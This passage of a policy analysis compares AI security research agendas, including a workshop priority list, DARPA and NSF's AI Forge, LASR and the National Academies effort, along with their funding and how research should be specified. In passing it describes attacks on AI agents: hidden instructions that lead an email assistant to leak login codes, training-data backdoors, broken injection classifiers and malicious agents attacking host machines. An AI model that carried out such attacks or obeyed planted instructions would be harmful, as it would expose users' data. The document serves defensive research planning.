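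2. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5.
3. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take.
4. Researchers searched public sources to count existing efforts on each project.

The group then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

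They selected the top projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness, merged three that concerned information sharing, and arrived at 18 priorities under four themes.

| Theme | Priorities |
|---|---|
| Strategy and policy | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states; security standards; analysis of how AI capabilities could affect society; a hub for guidance and training materials; a common terminology |
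| Cooperation between government and companies | Joint investment; background checks for sensitive staff; sharing of threats and incidents; plans for responding to incidents |
| Engineering and assurance | Hardware that protects models and data while in use; AI that writes more secure code; protocols for audits; a tamper-proof module for model parameters; specifications for top-level red-teaming |
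| Agents | Permission frameworks; formal verification, which means mathematical proof that a system has certain security properties; a framework for managing risk; threat models for agents that attack the computers they run on |

The deterrence strategy scored highest for importance (46.89), followed by sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies (46.75), permission frameworks (46.00), protective hardware (42.73) and secure code (41.00). This order means little because a single rating could change it. The group converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so changing one rating from 4 to 5 would add 90 points to a project's total. With 14 raters, that raises the average by 6.4, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place. The experts also disagreed more than usual about deterrence, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 1.12 on the original scale, compared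 with an average of 0.89 across all projects.

The cost-effectiveness ranking is quite different. The guidance hub came first with 2.29, although its importance was only 8.75, while permission frameworks scored 0.03. This may be partly because the formula divides a project's value equally among everyone working on it, so a tenth effort counts for a tenth as much as the first. That makes sense for a hub, since one good hub is probably enough, but less sense for unsolved research problems, where most attempts fail. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of solving a problem, the tenth would still add 39% (0.9^9) as much as the first. The ranking therefore probably undervalues difficult research that many teams are already attempting.

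Gekker and colleagues disclose several commercial interests. Irregular sells red-teaming, evaluations and audits, and could benefit if governments and companies adopt the recommendations. Two of its founders, who own part of the company, are among the paper's senior and contributing authors. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author is a founder of Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring agents. RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations.

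Audit protocols and red-teaming specifications, the two priorities closest to Irregular's business, scored second and third highest for cost-effectiveness. This does not prove bias, because a recommendation can be both profitable and right. But the best argument for outside testing is its record, not these scores. UK AISI, for example, found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

### Why the two agendas differ

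The two groups define the field differently. For Gekker and colleagues, AI security includes preventing the theft of model parameters, judging whether models help hackers, using AI to defend ordinary computers, and containing agents that turn malicious. None of their 18 priorities is specifically about poisoned training data or adversarial examples. AI Forge's five challenges don't cover parameter theft.

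The definition affects which defences look worthwhile. Gekker and colleagues, for example, suggest building a network that provably stops an agent from uploading more than a set amount of data. With a limit of one megabyte a day, a thief would need about 2,700 years to extract a model whose parameters fill a terabyte. But a six-digit login code contains only about 20 bits of information, so the same limit would not stop an email assistant from leaking a code it had just read.

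The agendas also serve different purposes. DARPA needs problems that a university team can work on for a year, which rules out a national deterrence strategy. It regards a problem's difficulty, and companies' lack of interest in it, as reasons to fund research. Gekker and colleagues use a formula in which difficulty lowers a project's score, so it favours institutional projects that somebody could start soon with known methods. Their choice of participants probably mattered too, since they recruited largely through professional networks and acknowledge that this may have introduced bias.

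Neither agenda can replace the other. Scientific research is needed to find a way to train a safe model on hostile data, and companies need to share incident reports so that others learn quickly when attackers have hijacked a company's agents. The institutional work can move ahead without a scientific breakthrough. MeriTalk reports that in November 2026 NIST set out plans to update its main guidance on incident response for AI and to create a community where organisations can exchange lessons. Such exchanges could give AI Forge's researchers realistic threat models, which they would otherwise have to invent.

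### Two efforts with little to show yet

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, are preparing a paper on research priorities for securing AI. NSF funded the project with a $250,000 grant that ran from September 2025 to August 2026, according to NSF's *EAGER*. The paper will cover the limits of conventional security, new vulnerabilities and defences, and gaps in knowledge. It will emphasise protecting AI systems rather than using AI to attack or defend other computers, according to the National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*.

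Experts met on 20 and 21 April 2026 to inform the National Academies' paper. The agenda (National Academies, *Securing AI Systems*, 2026) included sessions on threat modelling, agents, evaluation and adapting older security principles, and a talk on the need to shorten research cycles. D'Amico (2026), in *Securing AI Systems*, quotes an NSF adviser who called the problem "incredibly urgent". In August the National Academies still listed the paper as in progress, and it does not appear to have come out since.

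The British government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024 with £8.2 million from a national security fund (LASR, 2024). Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that connects researchers with industry. LASR defines AI security as the defence of AI models, applications and connected systems against adversaries, according to Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security*. This definition is much closer to AI Forge's than to the one Gekker and colleagues use.

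LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* lists three areas of work (supply chains, agents and the computing infrastructure that AI depends on) but reports no findings. LASR's partners have published relevant research. The Turing Institute, for example, took part in the experiment that planted backdoors with 250 documents. But UK AISI presents that study as its own work with the institute and Anthropic, so it is not clear evidence of what LASR's money has achieved.

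### How much money there is

In October 2026 the US Department of War listed AI Forge as a $40 million joint project with NSF, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. DARPA had told universities to expect projects to cost $750,000 to $3 million or more, and the first round capped each project at $1.5 million. At that limit, $40 million would pay for about 26 projects, before administrative costs. If the programme's three research areas received equal shares, adversarial robustness would get about nine projects. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions in August but no active projects or published results.

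Other public sources are smaller still. UK AISI's Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies and philanthropists set up in late 2023, has just over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Both also fund research on subjects other than attacks on learned systems.

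Spending on AI itself is far larger. The Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing in the 2027 fiscal year (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*), which is about 740 times the sum for AI Forge. The comparison exaggerates the neglect of security, because data centres cost far more than research teams and some of that computing may support security work. Governments are also willing to spend more on testing. In October, Britain announced an extra £120 million for its AI Security Institute (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), nearly 15 times what LASR received at its launch.

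The Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that philanthropies fund about $1 of safety and security research for every $400 spent each year on advancing AI capabilities, and that almost none of that dollar goes to work at the intersection of AI and cybersecurity. The ratio excludes spending by governments and, more importantly, by AI companies, which fund large projects such as GPT-Red. Nobody has published a sound figure for total spending on defence research. The estimate does show that researchers independent of the AI companies, who are the most likely to publish their methods and test the companies' claims, receive very little funding.

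### What every agenda should specify

Independent work gets so little money that funders can hardly afford projects that produce unusable results. Past defences that failed or were neglected suggest six things funders should settle before a project begins.

Each project needs an explicit threat model, which DARPA already requires of researchers who work on poisoning. For the email assistant, a team might assume that the attacker wants the user's login codes, knows exactly how the assistant works, and can send 20 messages and spend $1,000 but cannot alter the model or the user's computer. Other researchers can then tell whether a new attack refutes the team's claim about its defense, and companies can check whether the claim covers their products.

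The tests should be both adaptive and reproducible, but it is hard to do both. Researchers can compare results from year to year if the attacker never changes, but developers can then train their models to beat it. Changing the attacker every time makes the results reflect current dangers but hides any trend. Funders could ask for each defence to be tested against both last year's attacker and the best current one, with the same number of attempts. An improvement against last year's attacker alone would suggest that developers had only trained their models to beat that attacker.

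Making research reproducible also means deciding what to release. AI Forge expects its teams to publish their results under permissive open-source licences, according to GovSignals. But a team working on adaptive attackers or benchmarks might well build a tool that still works against products in use, so the programme will need an exception that allows restricted sharing.

Researchers also need access to leading models and computing power, and the kind of access they need depends on what they study. Someone who studies jailbreaks may only have to send queries. A team that scans for backdoors needs the model's parameters, and a team that studies poisoning has to train models itself. The experiment with 250 documents required training 72 models. AI Forge's first round offers models and computing through the cloud and sets no fixed limit for each project, but credits for queries would be of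 little use to researchers who study poisoning. NSF describes access to AI infrastructure across the United States as "highly uneven" in its announcement of a $100 million programme to widen it.

Government testers have better access to models than most academics. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards or none (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Researchers working on defences would benefit from the same arrangement, though companies will reasonably want to vet recipients.

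A research agenda has to change as fast as the technology. DARPA and NSF plan to revise AI Forge's challenges every six months. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, put the doubling time of AI's cybersecurity capabilities at about five months. At that rate, capabilities grow about 2.3-fold between revisions and 5.3-fold during a 12-month project. A team that chose its test attacker on the first day could finish with a defence against far weaker attacks than criminals can launch by then.

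Revising the list of challenges does not help a project that has already started. It would be better to replace the attacker halfway through the project and keep the same research question. Some questions, such as how to trace what influenced an agent's action, may take years to answer, and researchers who expect the topic to change every six months will choose smaller ones. AI Forge's 12-month project limit already encourages smaller questions.

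Funders should also plan for adoption. NSF says AI Forge tests the hypothesis that early research, shared before companies compete over it, speeds up adoption by industry and government. Each project ends with a demonstration to the programme's governing council, but a successful demonstration does not show that a defence will be adopted. Teams could name a likely adopter at the start and report what that company would want to know, including how many legitimate requests the defence blocks, how much delay it adds and who will maintain its rules. Gekker and colleagues similarly argue that organisations will not use formal verification if it stops agents from doing productive work.

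LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* makes commercialisation one of the laboratory's main aims. Commercialisation suits defences that protect the paying customer, but defences that mainly protect other people may need public funding or a legal requirement.

The last requirement is a rule for abandoning work that has failed. Both agendas describe success in more detail than failure. A team could agree in advance to give up a defence if the best available attacker, allowed 200 attempts at each scenario, breaks more than 10 of 50 scenarios that the team has never seen. If the attacker could break 10% of all such scenarios, the team would have only about a 1% chance of wrongly abandoning the defence. If the attacker could break 40%, the team would have about a 0.2% chance of wrongly keeping it. Fifty scenarios are therefore enough to distinguish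 a promising defence from a bad one, but not from a slightly better one.

Deciding when to give up on a whole approach is harder, because one broken classifier for hidden instructions proves little about the next. But the four that Nasr and colleagues attacked all failed in most scenarios, so a funder could reasonably ask anyone proposing a fifth how it would differ. Companies might keep using the existing classifiers against crude attacks while research money goes to other approaches.

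### Whether automated research will favour attackers or defenders

AI systems such as GPT-Red and Google DeepMind's teams of attacking agents already do some of this research. As they improve, they could shorten the time between an idea and a result for both attackers and defenders, though probably not equally.

The National Academies concluded in a June 2026 publication that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term because it reduces the time, expertise and effort that attacks require, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. Over a longer period, AI could favour defenders if they invest in continuous detection and repair. The publication is mainly about ordinary software, which defenders can usually patch. Learned behaviour is harder to repair, so attackers may keep their advantage longer against learned systems.

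Attack research is easier to automate than defence research because one success is enough, and a computer can detect it immediately. An automated researcher told to lower the attack success rate on a static benchmark could produce hundreds of defences that fail against attackers who adapt to them. Automating defence research safely therefore requires testing every candidate defence against a strong adaptive attacker.

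Attackers also have fewer steps that AI cannot speed up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes three weeks of research and one week of preparation, while a defence takes 12 weeks of research and 24 weeks for companies to install and users to accept. If AI makes the research ten times faster and changes nothing else, the times become

attack: 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 weeks, down from 4

defence: 1.2 + 24 = 25.2 weeks, down from 36

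The attacker becomes about three times as fast, while the defender saves less than a third of its time. Automating research further would hardly help the defender, but faster installation would.

A case from October 2026 shows why that last step matters. Research using AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and governments and companies took sites offline while they hurried to protect them. The emergency arose because so many sites needed repair at once. Britain has since set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for AI agents that strengthen cyber defences, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Finding more flaws will help only if the owners of the affected systems can fix them quickly.

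Defenders have some advantages. A company can attack its own model before release, knowing all its parameters and safeguards, and can often use a stronger model to do so than outsiders have. If it finds a weakness, it can retrain the model once for all its customers. These advantages are greatest for the companies that build the leading models, and much smaller for a firm whose email assistant runs on last year's model.

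Formal verification is more promising for defenders. Gekker and colleagues expect AI coding agents to make proofs easier to produce and practical for more of the software around a model. An automated researcher can use a proof checker to find out immediately and reliably whether a proof is valid, much as an automated attacker can see whether a theft succeeded. For example, an AI system could write the program that controls what an email assistant sends, along with a proof that no message goes to an unapproved address. People would still have to decide which addresses to approve.

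Over the next few years, automated research will probably help attackers more than defenders wherever protection depends on a model's judgement. Defenders could gain more where ordinary software enforces the limits, provided companies install what researchers produce. Funders can help defenders by giving defence researchers early access to the strongest automated attackers, and by paying for proofs that the software controlling what agents may do works correctly.
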